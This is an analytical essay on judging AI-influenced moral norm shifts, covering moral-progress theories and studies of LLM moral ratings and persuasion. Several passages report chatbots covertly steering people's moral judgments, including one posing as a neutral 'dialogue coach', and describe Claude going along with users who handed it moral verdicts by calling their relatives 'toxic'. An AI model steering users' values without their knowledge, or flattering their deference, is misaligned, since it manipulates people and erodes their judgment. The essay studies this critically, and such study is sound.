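Buchanan and Powell sort moral progress into ten types: better compliance with valid norms, better moral concepts, better understandings of the virtues, better motivation, better reasoning, proper moralization, proper demoralization, and better understandings of moral standing, of morality itself and of justice. Moralization and demoralization, which concern whether people treat some conduct as a moral matter, are the most useful for judging a norm shift.

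Proper moralization happens when people rightly come to condemn something they used to accept. In sixteenth-century Paris, crowds watched cats being burned for entertainment. Nearly everyone would now call this cruel, and the cats' suffering was just as real then.

Proper demoralization is the reverse, where people rightly stop condemning something harmless. Medieval Christians condemned lending money at interest as a sin, but most people now consider an ordinary loan morally acceptable. Sauer and colleagues point out that needless moral rules do a lot of psychological and material harm, so removing one is a gain even if nobody becomes kinder or more honest.

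The word "proper" expresses the moral judgment in both types. Someone who believes that all interest exploits borrowers will accept that demoralization took place but deny that it was proper. Judging whether it was proper requires asking whom the conduct hurts and what harm the rule against it does, and the answers can depend on circumstances. Buchanan and Powell suggest that the norm against unmarried women having children might be worth keeping in an unjust society that gives poor single mothers little support. In a society that supports them, the same norm would mainly add stigma. So the fall Gallup recorded in acceptance of having a baby outside marriage isn't regress by definition, but a defender of the stricter view would have to show what the norm now protects people from.

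### Local and global claims

A local claim, such as "fewer employees in this company now pad their expenses", is much easier to defend than a global one, such as "AI has made people more moral". An improvement in one place may coincide with regress elsewhere, even within the same society. There may also be no common scale. If people became more honest at work and less patient with their relatives, nobody could work out the net change without deciding how to weigh honesty against patience. For these reasons, Buchanan and Powell present even the abolition of slavery as a local improvement, other things being equal, and not as proof that the world as a whole is morally better.

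Buchanan and Powell describe a dilemma, taken from the philosopher Gerald Gaus, for measuring moral progress by how close a society is to an ideal one. If the ideal is similar to our own society, we can judge it fairly reliably, but it probably shares our society's blind spots. If it is very different, we don't know enough about how people would live in it to be confident that it is ideal.

Gaus therefore favours modest improvements on the status quo. Buchanan and Powell warn that this can leave in place deep injustices that people may not see. They think the risk is generally worth taking if disadvantaged people can make themselves heard and society tolerates bold experiments in living. A claim that an AI-driven shift is a local improvement needs similar safeguards. For instance, a survey of satisfied managers is poor evidence that a new workplace norm is better for the staff.

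### When the standards may have changed too

People who judge a norm usually learned their standards in the culture that produced it. If they had grown up in imperial China, they might have approved of foot-binding. Past generations also made grave moral errors with great confidence, so the present generation has reason to doubt its own moral judgments.

AI makes this circularity worse because the chatbots that changed a norm may also have changed the standards people use to judge it. If a model persuades people that personal freedom matters more than family duty, they will approve of a weaker norm of family care. They may not notice the influence. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* suggests that models may be effective moral persuaders because people often see them as having no personal agenda.

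Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, so a culture's standards can be mistaken and AI could move them towards the truth or away from it. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that realism best explains why so many societies have recently moved in the same liberal direction. As Sauer and colleagues explain his account, cognitive ability helps make people both less biased and more influential, so the least biased people tend to have influence and their views spread. Critics such as Cofnas and Hopster answer that liberal norms spread because they offer people safety and help societies cooperate and prosper, whether or not the norms are true.

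The dispute matters for AI because someone reasoning like Huemer could take agreement between different companies' models on a moral question as a sign that they had found the truth. But the models could agree merely because they learn from overlapping text and their developers try to avoid similar kinds of offence. Realism implies that there is a correct answer but doesn't give the analyst a way to check it.

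Some relativists deny that any common standard exists for comparing cultures. They can still criticise a society for failing to meet its own standards. But once AI has changed those standards, they have no neutral way to choose between the old set and the new one. At most, an analyst could report that the new norm is worse by the old standards and better by the new ones.

Proceduralists look at how people arrive at their norms. Constructivists hold that valid norms are those an idealised process of reasoning would produce. Real reasoning always falls short of the ideal, so its results stay open to revision. Buchanan and Powell reach a similar practical conclusion, that judgments of progress are provisional, without choosing between realism and constructivism. They think these judgments are more reliable when people have good information, including information about what happens when they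 follow the norm. People also need to know the alternatives, hear from those whom discussion usually excludes, and guard against predictable biases.

Inequality is one of the strongest sources of bias. Buchanan and Powell describe a letter, quoted by Tocqueville, from an aristocratic woman in pre-revolutionary France to her daughter. She writes as an affectionate grandmother, then mentions approvingly that the authorities have tortured the leader of a local tax protest to death and hanged thirteen others. Discrimination can also produce evidence that seems to justify it. If a society denies women an education, few of them will be able to show that they would have benefited from it.

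These conditions suggest ways to reduce the circularity, though they don't remove it. An analyst can apply criteria published before chatbots were common, such as Nussbaum's list, and include judges who rarely use AI as well as those who use it daily. If the new norm is better by both the older and the newer standards, AI's influence on the standards is less likely to explain the verdict. If the results differ, the analyst should report both, since the older standards may have been unjust. Today's judges also have to interpret the older criteria, and AI may have influenced how they understand words such as "affiliation".

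*Socially Disruptive Technologies, Moral Progress, and Rule Following* (Lane, 2025) describes a more serious possibility, that technology can disrupt the agreement moral inquiry depends on. Inquiry makes progress only if people already agree in many of their judgments about particular cases. The mechanical ventilator disrupted such agreement by making it unclear what a doctor's duty of care required. If people learned from different models to apply "harm" or "consent" differently, they might endorse the same criterion and still be unable to use it to settle an argument.

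### Progress as learning

The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi tries to define progress without a prior list of good outcomes. In *Précis*, Jaeggi (2025) describes progress as a learning process through which a society solves its problems, and regression as what happens when something blocks or reverses that learning. Like the philosopher Philip Kitcher, she sees progress as movement away from a problem rather than towards a known goal. She wants to avoid ranking all societies on a single scale with Western ones at the top, as colonial powers did to justify violence.

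Jaeggi focuses on what she calls second-order problems. When the rains fail in a farming society, the food shortage is a first-order problem. If droughts come regularly and the society never builds grain stores, its inability to respond is a second-order problem. For her, progress means overcoming these second-order problems, so that the society has "learned to learn".

On this account, judging the care norm means checking whether the country can notice that its arrangements are failing and revise them. AI might help by showing exhausted carers that their difficulties are common. It might also block learning if each carer got private comfort from a chatbot and the country never recognised a shared problem. Support for the duty could be 55% in either case, so that figure can't settle whether the country is learning.

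Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, objects that we can identify progress directly, by its results. We can say that things have become better when infant mortality falls or gay people can live without fear of violence, without first examining how people learned. Sauer argues that learning isn't sufficient for progress, because the Nazi officials at the Wannsee Conference applied their experience to the "problem" of murdering millions of people. He also thinks learning isn't necessary, because governments that legalised gay marriage gave more people access to an existing institution without having to unblock any capacity for solving problems.

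Jaeggi could answer that the Wannsee officials closed themselves off from experience and so weren't learning in her sense. But she would then have to say which experiences they should have taken in, above all those of their victims, and it is hard to do that without already judging the outcome. I think Sauer is right on this point. Jaeggi's questions are still useful when nobody knows yet whether a norm is better, because a society that can detect its mistakes has a better chance of correcting the norm if it turns out to be one.

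Sauer also doubts that her approach avoids ranking societies, since it implies that a society that has learned less has progressed less. He doesn't regard this as a reason to stop judging, because having progressed further doesn't give a society the right to invade others, just as reading better than second-graders doesn't give adults the right to use force against them.

Sauer gives two answers to the circularity problem. First, past cultures were rarely unanimous. The enslaved people of the American South, for example, did not think slavery was fine. Second, the disagreement between past and present isn't symmetrical, because later views often grew out of experience with the earlier ones. He proposes asking people who have tried both arrangements which they prefer, a test he traces to John Stuart Mill. He knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back.

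The test is harder to apply to norms influenced by AI. Most of these norms are too new for people to have lived under them for long, and children who grow up with chatbots won't have tried the alternative. Persuasion can also produce the preference the test relies on, as with Bob, the imagined convert to conspiracy theories. The test would be more convincing if people still preferred the new norm after they had stopped using the model, or if those who had always disliked the old norm explained how it had harmed them.

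### Care and fairness against loyalty and authority

For his comparison of moral foundations, published in November 2025, Kirgis asked 21 models, the newest from early 2025, to rate 116 short scenes from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"). He then compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. The scenes include a student copying a classmate's exam answers (fairness), an employee joking with competitors about his company's bad year (loyalty), and a girl taking the car after her father told her not to (authority).

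The models ranked the scenes in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was widest for loyalty. Kirgis suggests that loyalty may often conflict with honesty, which developers train models to value, but his study can't identify the cause.

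How unusual the models look depends on the people they are compared with. In *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), 1,282 Norwegians scored loyalty, authority and purity 5 to 7 points below care and fairness, on scales from 6 to 36. They answered a different questionnaire from the models, so the figures don't show that the models match Norwegians, but they do show that people can have the same ordering without any AI. According to *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), cultures differ most on authority, loyalty and purity, so an American baseline is least likely to represent other cultures in these areas.

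Findings also conflict on whether more capable models are further from human views. Kirgis found that they are, but *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Abdulhai and colleagues that found larger models matched human values more closely. More recent evidence supports a gap between models and people, at least for values in general. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that closed-source models were on average 87% further from the global human average than people typically are from one another, and open-source models 43% further. Most of the leading models were closest to a cluster of values that people endorse strongly but that isn't typical of people.

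None of this shows that human norms have changed, and a distance from average opinion isn't a moral error. The average American of 1800 would have been a poor standard for views on slavery. The criteria apply only to a further possibility, that people come to weigh these concerns as the models do:

| Criterion | Verdict on such a shift | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding circle | Mostly progress | Loyalty favours insiders, so weaker loyalty leaves more room for concern about outsiders |
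| Proper demoralization | Progress for some norms | Taboos on harmless conduct, such as interracial marriage, often appealed to purity or authority |
| Better compliance with valid norms | Regress, if duties of loyalty and obedience are valid | People would take breaches of those duties less seriously |
| Nussbaum's capabilities | Progress in some areas, regress in others | People may gain freedom to plan their own lives and lose some of the support of a close group |
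| Overall happiness | Neither, until someone measures it | Dissenters and outsiders may gain while families and teams lose |
| Jaeggi's learning process | Neither, on this evidence | A new weighting is a result, and her account judges how a society reached it |

Niemi and Young (2016), in *Justice and the Moral Lexicon*, give some support to the favourable verdicts. They report that people who strongly endorse loyalty, authority and purity are more likely to blame victims of violence, even after allowing for political orientation. When completing a sentence about the cause of a rape, such people more often chose the pronoun that referred to the victim. This is a correlation across people, so it doesn't show that weakening someone's loyalty would make that person blame victims less. It also doesn't measure the good that loyalty does, such as keeping friends together through a long illness.

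The verdicts conflict mainly because "loyalty" covers many different norms. An employee who reports a colleague's fraud and one who abandons a colleague in trouble both show less loyalty, but only the first change looks like progress. The employee who jokes about his company's results has probably done little good or harm. An analyst should therefore assess particular norms, such as whether people report fraud or visit sick friends, rather than the overall weight people give to loyalty.

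Checking whether the models' ratings carry over to their advice would also help. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites studies in which models' concrete judgments departed from the principles they endorsed, and in which models adapted their moral reasons to the user's apparent identity. A model that rates disloyalty leniently on a questionnaire might still tell a conservative user to stand by their family.

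### Wider meanings for "abuse" and "bullying"

Concept creep is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. His original examples were abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. As *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* explains, such a concept can creep horizontally, to new kinds of conduct, or vertically, to milder conduct. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a less powerful one. The concept crept horizontally when people applied it to adults at work, shunning and online messages, and vertically when they applied it to acts that were unintentional, happened once or targeted someone of equal or greater power.

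Haslam described this years before ChatGPT, so AI didn't start it. A model that gives extra weight to care might speed it up by calling more things "abusive", but questionnaire ratings can't show whether models do this or whether their users start to do the same.

*Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two popular readings of society's growing attention to harm. One, often associated with the political left, is that people have started to notice suffering they used to ignore. The other, often associated with the right, is that people have become over-sensitive and see themselves as fragile victims. Either reading could be true of a particular word in a particular setting.

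Singer's criterion mostly favours the wider concepts, because they bring moral attention to more people's suffering. Proper moralization also favours them in the clearest horizontal cases. For example, adults can torment a colleague as deliberately as children torment a classmate, so there is no good reason to reserve the word "bullying" for children. Niemi and Young argue that broader concepts help people with little power gain recognition for mistreatment. They note that in the 1940s and 1950s it was normal to emphasise how victims had brought crimes on themselves.

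Vertical creep is harder to defend, particularly when the concept no longer requires intent. Buchanan and Powell count it as progress that people came to judge responsibility by what a person knew and chose, and not only by what the person caused. Punishing someone as a bully for a single unintended slight would reverse that progress. But a word can describe an injury without assigning blame. *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention* gives the example of "racism", which once referred mainly to a belief in superior and inferior races and now often covers any process that keeps a subordinate group excluded, intentionally or not. When people use the wider meaning to judge institutions, it fits another of Buchanan and Powell's types of progress, the recognition of structural injustice. It becomes troubling if they use it to condemn an individual who did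 not intend to exclude anyone.

Under both the happiness criterion and Nussbaum's capabilities, whether a new definition is better depends on what happens to the people it labels. Suppose a company's old definition of bullying covers 20 incidents a year, all serious enough for dismissal. A wider definition covers 100, of which 50 are that serious. The change protects the victims of 30 more serious incidents, but if the company dismisses everyone it labels a bully, 50 people a year will lose their jobs unfairly. If the label leads only to a conversation with a manager, the same definition could be a clear improvement.

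Haslam worries about people in the position of those 50, and also that broad definitions trivialise the worst abuse. Niemi and Young respond that he too is appealing to a wide concept of harm. This is fair, but it doesn't answer the worry, because losing a job unfairly is a harm on almost any definition. More usefully, they suggest recognising a harmful act without permanently casting anyone as victim or offender. Restorative justice takes this approach. Offenders hear from the people they hurt and get a chance to make amends.

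Widening a word's meaning can also make no moral difference. Buchanan and Powell suspect that better concepts count as moral progress only if they improve people's conduct, motives or virtues. If staff start saying "bullying" where they used to say "rudeness", but nobody behaves, complains or punishes differently, the workplace is morally no better or worse.

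## Judging how people came to accept the new norm

How people came to accept a norm can still matter even if the norm has changed for the better and AI caused much of the change. They may have heard good reasons and agreed with them, or adopted the new norm without ever thinking about it.

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI assistant to draft their messages. Whenever someone complains to a colleague, the assistant adds a charitable guess at the reason, such as "I expect you were short of time". Staff usually leave the sentence in, and none of them notices the pattern across drafts. After two years, they blame each other less for mistakes, expect the same patience in return and enjoy their work more.

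### Does a bad route rule out progress?

On the broad view, which Sauer defends, any morally desirable change is moral progress, so the company has made some. The philosopher Federico Bina reports that Sauer sees the appeal of distinguishing between reducing what is bad, such as deaths from tsunamis, and reducing wrongs, which somebody must have committed. But Sauer thinks the distinction matters little, because most improvements in health, wealth and safety came from people cooperating to make life better. Philip Kitcher goes further and accepts progress by pure accident. In his example, a poor country makes progress when the world suddenly wants a substance that only it can supply.

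The narrow view corresponds to Buchanan and Powell's "robust" sense of moral progress, in which a change counts only if it exercises or improves people's moral capacities. These are the capacities to have moral concepts, to make and appreciate moral arguments, to care about moral consistency and to act from moral motives. Buchanan and Powell also accept a weaker sense, which covers improvements that people bring about from self-interest. The only sense they reject is one that would count a fall in disease as moral progress even if it happened only because the parasites died out by chance.

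Murder rates in Europe have fallen about fiftyfold since the fifteenth century. If people at first refrained from killing only because the state punished murderers and trade rewarded peaceful dealing, the early fall was not robust moral progress. Many people have since come to believe that killing strangers is wrong, so a change can start with incentives and become robust progress later.

The company's staff left the sentences in to save effort, which is not a moral motive. That is enough for the weaker sense. But the robust sense also includes changes that improve moral capacities, whatever produced them. The change therefore qualifies if staff have become better at imagining what a colleague is dealing with, even though it bypassed their judgment, but not if they have only picked up a polite formula. So the narrow view excludes fewer bad ways of reaching a new norm than one might expect.

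Bina proposes that a change is progress if it increases people's agency or if their agency drives it. By agency he means the ability to imagine alternative goals and actions, weigh the reasons for them, revise one's values in light of new information, and act independently of social pressure, habit and bias. Agency comes in degrees, and so does the moral worth of a change. He gives the fall in deaths from lightning some worth, but much less than the abolition of slavery, in which people had to break with oppressive norms. If well-being rises by luck and nobody's agency increases, he does not count the change as moral progress.

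By this standard, the company's case depends on what staff can now do. An employee has gained agency if they used to assume that a late colleague was lazy and now consider three explanations, but has lost some if they can no longer consider that a colleague might be taking advantage. Anyone who cares only about well-being will object that the happier workplace is better either way. Bina answers by imagining slaves whose owners treat them more kindly, and who are content because they can see no alternative. He doubts that we would accept this as an improvement in the sense that matters.

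A problem for Bina's account is whose agency counts. He accepts a welfare programme as progress if people deliberately create it for the worst-off, even if the worst-off gain only well-being. By the same reasoning, the change at the company could be progress if the developer added the sentences on purpose to protect junior staff, but not if they were an accident of training. Yet the staff would have gone through the same process in both cases. Bina could reply that secret steering reduces the agency of the people steered. That seems right, but then the change should be judged by how the influence affected the staff, not by the developer's good intentions.

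Much of this dispute is about how to use the word "progress", and an analyst can avoid it by reporting that the norm is better and the route was poor. A poor route is still a practical concern. As Bina argues, people who understand the reasons for a change can justify it to others, pass it on and keep it going. The company's staff would have little to say to a new manager who called their patience weakness, and the next version of the assistant could undo the change as quietly as the last one produced it. They may also apply the norm where it doesn't belong, by finding excuses for a colleague who harasses people. (Whether a hidden influence can wrong people without harming them is a separate question.)

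Unnoticed repetition can't by itself discredit a norm, because parents teach children to be kind in much the same way. But children usually hear the reasons later and can argue with them. The company's staff have had no chance to do so, because nobody has told them there is anything to argue about.

### Knowing the source and being able to resist

One test is whether people would still accept the change if they knew its source. The company could tell its staff what the assistant had been doing. If they laughed and stayed patient, that would be somewhat reassuring.

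The test can fail in two ways. People may reject a good norm just because it came from a machine. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* describes research on "algorithm aversion", a tendency to distrust advice from algorithms that may be particularly strong on moral questions. People may also accept a bad norm because knowing about an influence doesn't remove it. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment by Williams-Ceci and others in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias. It would be better to ask people who have never used the assistant whether they would be happy for it to change them in this way.

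Another test is whether people could have resisted. In one sense the staff could, since they were able to delete any of the sentences. But people are unlikely to resist an influence they haven't noticed. And once patience has become the norm, anyone who refuses to show it will face disapproval from colleagues who never mention the assistant.

Being unable to resist a new belief isn't always a bad sign. Someone who follows a mathematical proof can't help believing the conclusion, and someone who watches footage from a slaughterhouse may be unable to go on believing that the animals feel nothing. The test is whether the person would have resisted if the proof had contained a mistake or the footage had been fake.

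### Persuading people in opposite directions

We can therefore ask whether the same method would have worked as well for the opposite norm. Suppose the assistant had added "I assume you forgot again", and staff had become suspicious of each other just as readily as they became patient. Their acceptance of patience would then be no evidence that patience is better. If a method persuades 70% of people whether the norm is good or bad, its success doesn't change the odds that the norm is good. If it persuades 70% when the norm is good and 35% when it is bad, its success doubles those odds.

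Teng and colleagues ran one of two relevant experiments from 2026. Their chatbot secretly tried to lower participants' ratings of immorality when they were above 5 and raise them when they were below 5. Posing as a neutral "dialogue coach", it discussed each act with a participant for five minutes. One such act was a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. The chatbot encouraged leniency by bringing up the pressure on the wrongdoer or the chance of putting things right, and strictness by bringing up foreseeable harm and the duties of the wrongdoer's role.

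Both shifts lasted for two weeks. Among the 26 people the chatbot pushed in both directions, the push toward strictness moved ratings about three times as far as the push toward leniency.

The chatbot seemed to persuade people in both directions, but it was always pushing them towards the middle of the scale, because their starting rating decided the direction. An even-handed discussion might have had the same effect by raising considerations that each person had missed. The control conversations can't rule this out, because they were about unrelated topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Extreme ratings also tend to become less extreme when people rate the same thing again. Teng and colleagues checked for this and found no immediate change in the control group's ratings that started above 5, but two weeks later those had fallen too.

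*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* provides a cleaner test because it randomly assigned which way the AI pushed each person. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to reason as a deontologist, who judges acts by moral rules, and another to reason as a utilitarian, who judges them by their results. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 on their own once more.

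Every dilemma asked whether some harmful act was appropriate. In ten of them, the act would bring about the best overall result, so rules and results conflicted. In the other ten it would do less good, so both outlooks rejected it. If a person rejects a share $r_{agree}$ of the acts when the outlooks agree and $r_{conflict}$ when they conflict, the standard formulas for the person's utilitarian score $U$ and deontological score $D$ are

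$$U = r_{agree} - r_{conflict}, \qquad D = \frac{r_{conflict}}{1 - U}$$

Someone who rejects nine out of ten acts when the outlooks agree, but five out of ten when they conflict, has $U = 0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ and $D = 0.5/0.6 \approx 0.83$. The table gives average scores on a standardised scale, where 0 is the average for the whole study and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Version of the model | Score | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
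|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The deontological version raised deontological scores by 0.83, and the utilitarian version raised utilitarian scores by 0.84. Two weeks later, 0.60 and 0.68 of those gains remained. A second study, with 274 Americans, added a control group that judged the dilemmas without AI. The gains over that group were again similar, at 0.63 and 0.61. So the method worked about equally well for both outlooks, and random assignment determined which one a participant moved towards.

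A person can score highly on both the deontological and utilitarian outlooks. In the second study, the deontological version also lowered utilitarian scores by 0.60, while the utilitarian version had no significant effect on deontological scores. The researchers take the lasting shifts as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their conclusions without adopting the principle behind them.

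The results suggest that participants responded to the reasons they heard without allowing enough for the ones they didn't hear. Philosophers have defended both outlooks with serious arguments, but each version of the model presented only one side. Jurors who hear only one side will tend to decide in its favour, even if they all follow the evidence carefully. The company's assistant is a worse case, since it gives staff hardly any reasons to respond to.

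Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by varying the quality of the arguments. If weak arguments moved people as far as strong ones, people's acceptance would have little to do with reasons. Researchers could also have each participant talk to both versions and see which shift persisted. Neither existing experiment included these conditions.

The opposite-norm test can also mislead. On an evenly balanced question, a careful thinker might move either way after hearing a good argument, and Teng and colleagues chose acts that an earlier group had rated near the middle of the scale. A method can also work in only one direction for reasons unrelated to the norm's merits. For example, people like to think of themselves as kind, so repetition may make them kinder more easily than it makes them suspicious. The company's assistant could then pass the test without giving anyone a reason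 to accept the norm.

### Endorsing the change afterwards

Asking people whether they are glad to have changed respects their judgment, and widespread regret would be a clear warning. But their approval is weak evidence if the influence also changed the standard by which they judge the change, as with Bob, the imagined convert to conspiracy theories. When the company's staff say whether it is good to have become more patient, their answers depend partly on how much they value patience, and the assistant has made them value it more.

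The second study in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* offers some evidence that a changed standard can affect judgments on subjects the AI never raised. After the dilemmas, participants considered 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and the torture of terrorists. The deontological version raised people's deontological scores, which lowered their willingness to vote for each of the 11 policies by an estimated 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The policies don't all belong to one political side, so a general move to the left or right wouldn't explain the drop. The researchers suggest that people who worry more about breaking moral rules prefer to leave existing policies alone.

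The study found no such effect for the utilitarian version. The policy estimates are also less certain than the shifts in scores, because they depend on the assumption that nothing else explains the link between people's deontological scores and their views on policy.

People's approval of a new norm can be weak evidence that they accepted it for good reasons. Suppose that 90% of staff would endorse a change if good reasons had brought it about, and 85% would endorse it if repetition had brought it about and also shifted their standards. An analyst who considers the two explanations equally likely asks one employee. If the employee approves, the probability of good reasons rises only from 50% to 51%. If the employee regrets the change, the probability of repetition rises from 50% to 60%. Regret is therefore more informative than approval in this example, but neither is conclusive.

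Approval of a new norm counts for more when people base it on something the AI didn't influence. If staff say they prefer the new norm because people now report mistakes sooner, the company can check that against its records. If they can only say that patience feels right, the analyst has learned little about how they came to feel that way.

### Handing moral judgments to a chatbot

People also ask AI to make moral judgments for them without the AI trying to persuade them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

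They define a value judgment as distorted when it doesn't reflect the person's own values. In their example, someone believes that a forest matters, but a conversation with an AI pressures them, without their noticing, into putting economic needs first. Since a transcript rarely shows a person's values, they measured the potential for distortion, which arises when users delegate moral judgments to the AI. Another Claude model graded each conversation from "none" to "severe". A user who regularly asks for verdicts such as "tell me if I'm a good person" counts as moderate, and one who says "I only trust your ethical guidance" counts as severe.

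In its own summary of the research, Anthropic estimates that severe cases occur in roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations, moderate cases in about 1 in 210, and mild cases in about 1 in 70. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe cases a day. These rates are approximate. The grader was within one level of the human grade on a four-level scale more than 95% of the time, but a one-level error could still confuse a moderate case with a severe one.

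The users asked questions like "am I wrong?", often about a partner or relative, and Claude would call the other person "toxic" or "narcissistic". Few argued with this. Covert manipulation was rare, and Anthropic concludes that people were voluntarily giving up their judgment and Claude was going along with it. These users could easily have resisted, so the ability to resist is little evidence that someone has thought a question through.

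Sharma and colleagues found no case in the main sample where a value judgment had actually become distorted. This is only slightly reassuring, because they could detect distortion only if the user showed some sign of it, such as regret, in the same conversation. A user who didn't notice their values had shifted would show no such sign.

To find out how users felt about these conversations, the researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgments received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average where there were signs that value judgments had actually become distorted, partly because regret was one of those signs. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs about reality still rated their conversations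 above average, as one would expect if the influence had also shaped their view of whether it had helped them.

The weakest part of the framework is its reliance on "authentic" values. Sharma and colleagues use the word for the deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, which they hold each person must discover for themselves. But parents, teachers, friends and advertisements shape everyone's values. To explain why a value learned from a grandmother is authentic and one learned from a chatbot isn't, we would have to say which influences are legitimate. The tests of how people came to accept a norm are attempts to work that out, so the idea of authenticity can't replace them.

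An authentic value can also be a bad one. Suppose a man sincerely believes that his wife should obey him, and a chatbot talks him out of it. His new judgment looks distorted because it conflicts with the values he started with. But if his values have changed too, the judgment is authentic. We can't tell from the definition which description is correct, and the change is probably for the better in either case.

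Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to others isn't always disempowering. Their framework does describe a real problem, since some users who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them later said "it wasn't me". For a shared norm, though, it is more practical to check whether people have heard the other side, whether they can give a reason of their own, and whether they stop applying the norm when that reason doesn't hold. The company could ask its staff about two imaginary colleagues, one who missed a deadline because her child was ill and one who misses every deadline because he knows that others will cover for him. If staff excuse both, they have acquired a habit, but if they excuse the first and confront the second, they have understood what patience is for, even if they first picked up the norm from a sentence they didn't notice in their drafts.

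## Whether agreement on better norms can still be a harm

Suppose AI helps a norm spread to nearly every community, and the norm is better than the ones it replaced. The communities that adopted it have gained, but almost none still do things differently. Philosophers have long asked whether that is a loss, and the question is more pressing now because so many people consult the same few language models.

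### The case for agreement

Nobody should regret that the rejection of slavery spread so widely. When a country gives up slavery, the people enslaved there are better off, however many other countries have already done so. A country that kept slavery would let others compare the two systems, but its enslaved people would suffer, and historical records already show what slavery does.

Agreement is also useful in itself. If half the builders in a town think a spoken promise binds them and half think only a written contract does, customers can't rely on a spoken promise until they find out which kind they are dealing with. Once all the builders treat spoken promises as binding, strangers can do business more easily.

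Even John Stuart Mill, who defended variety in how people live, accepted much of this. In *On Liberty* (1859), he expected the number of undisputed doctrines to grow as humanity improved, and thought human well-being could almost be measured by how many important truths people had stopped contesting. He also limited his defence of unusual ways of living to conduct that doesn't injure others, so it would not protect a minority that wanted to keep slaves.

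### What Mill thought people lose

Mill nevertheless thought that universal agreement has costs, even when people agree on the truth.

One harm is that people stop finding improvements. People make mistakes, and most of their beliefs are only partly true, so Mill wanted some people to try different "experiments of living" and show everyone else the results. For example, a village might let elderly neighbours share a house and a paid carer instead of moving to a care home or relying on their children for care at home. If AI advice led every village to the same good arrangement, people might never discover that sharing a house and carer was better.

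In *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Progress*, Tiribelli (2024), following Buchanan and Powell, lists exposure to other societies' practices among the preconditions of large-scale moral progress. People who never see another way of doing things have little reason to ask whether their own is best. Chatbots could tell them how other societies live, but *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models' answers with international surveys and found that the models understated how much societies differ on moral questions.

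Another harm is that people forget the reasons for a norm. They know what it is for while they have to defend it against opponents. Mill argued that once the opposition fades, people inherit the norm without thinking about it and eventually lose part of its meaning too. His example was the Christians of his day, who sincerely honoured maxims such as loving one's neighbour but judged their own conduct by the customs of their nation or class. People who hold a norm this way, like the staff who picked up patience from a writing assistant, may drop it at the first plausible objection or fail to see where it applies. Someone who condemns slavery only because everyone else does might not recognise forced labour under another name.

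Mill argued that to know why their own side of a moral question wins, people need to hear the other side, preferably from someone who believes it. He considered the objection that students learn the proofs of geometry without meeting anyone who denies the theorems. He replied that all the arguments in mathematics are on one side, while moral questions require people to weigh conflicting reasons.

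This reply is more convincing for some norms than for others. People learn far more about why slavery is wrong from reading the testimony of enslaved people than from meeting a sincere slave owner. But there are serious reasons for and against a duty to care for parents at home, and people who have heard only one side will probably apply the norm badly in unusual cases.

Mill concluded that the loss was "no trifling drawback" but did not outweigh the benefit of everyone recognising a truth. He wanted teachers to find a substitute for real opponents, as Socrates did by questioning people who repeated common opinions. A chatbot that argued the opposite case on request might be a substitute if it could produce the arguments real opponents would make.

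### Ten communities and one shared source

Variety can matter even when it doesn't improve the average. For example, ten communities might each have to choose between two norms, only one of which is right. They can choose independently, each with an 80% chance of being right, or all copy one source.

| How communities choose | Average number right | Chance that all are right | Chance that all are wrong |
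|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, each 80% reliable | 8 | 11% | about 1 in 10 million |
| All copy one source that is 80% reliable | 8 | 80% | 1 in 5 |
| All copy one source that is 90% reliable | 9 | 90% | 1 in 10 |

Suppose each of ten communities has an 80% chance of adopting the right norm. If they choose independently, the chance that all ten are wrong is $0.2^{10}$, or about 0.0000001. If they all copy one source that is right 80% of the time, that chance rises to 20%. However, the average number of communities that are right stays at eight, and the chance that all ten are right rises from about 11% to 80%. Someone who cares only about how many communities are right on average therefore has no reason to object to the copying.

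When the ten communities choose independently, one with the wrong norm can almost always find another with the right norm and compare results. It can't do this if all ten have copied the same mistake.

Copying the 90% source brings a real gain, since nine communities are right on average. But the chance that all are wrong is still about a million times higher than if they chose independently. Whether variety is worth one extra mistaken community depends on how well people learn from comparison. Suppose a community with the wrong norm adopts the right one with probability $q$ after seeing it elsewhere. On average, $8 + 2q$ of the independent communities will then be right, which exceeds nine if $q$ is above 50%. If each right community that sees the wrong norm also has a 5% chance of adopting it, $q$ has to be above about 67%. This is a demanding condition. Few slave owners in the American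 South changed their minds, for example, although they could see free states to the north.

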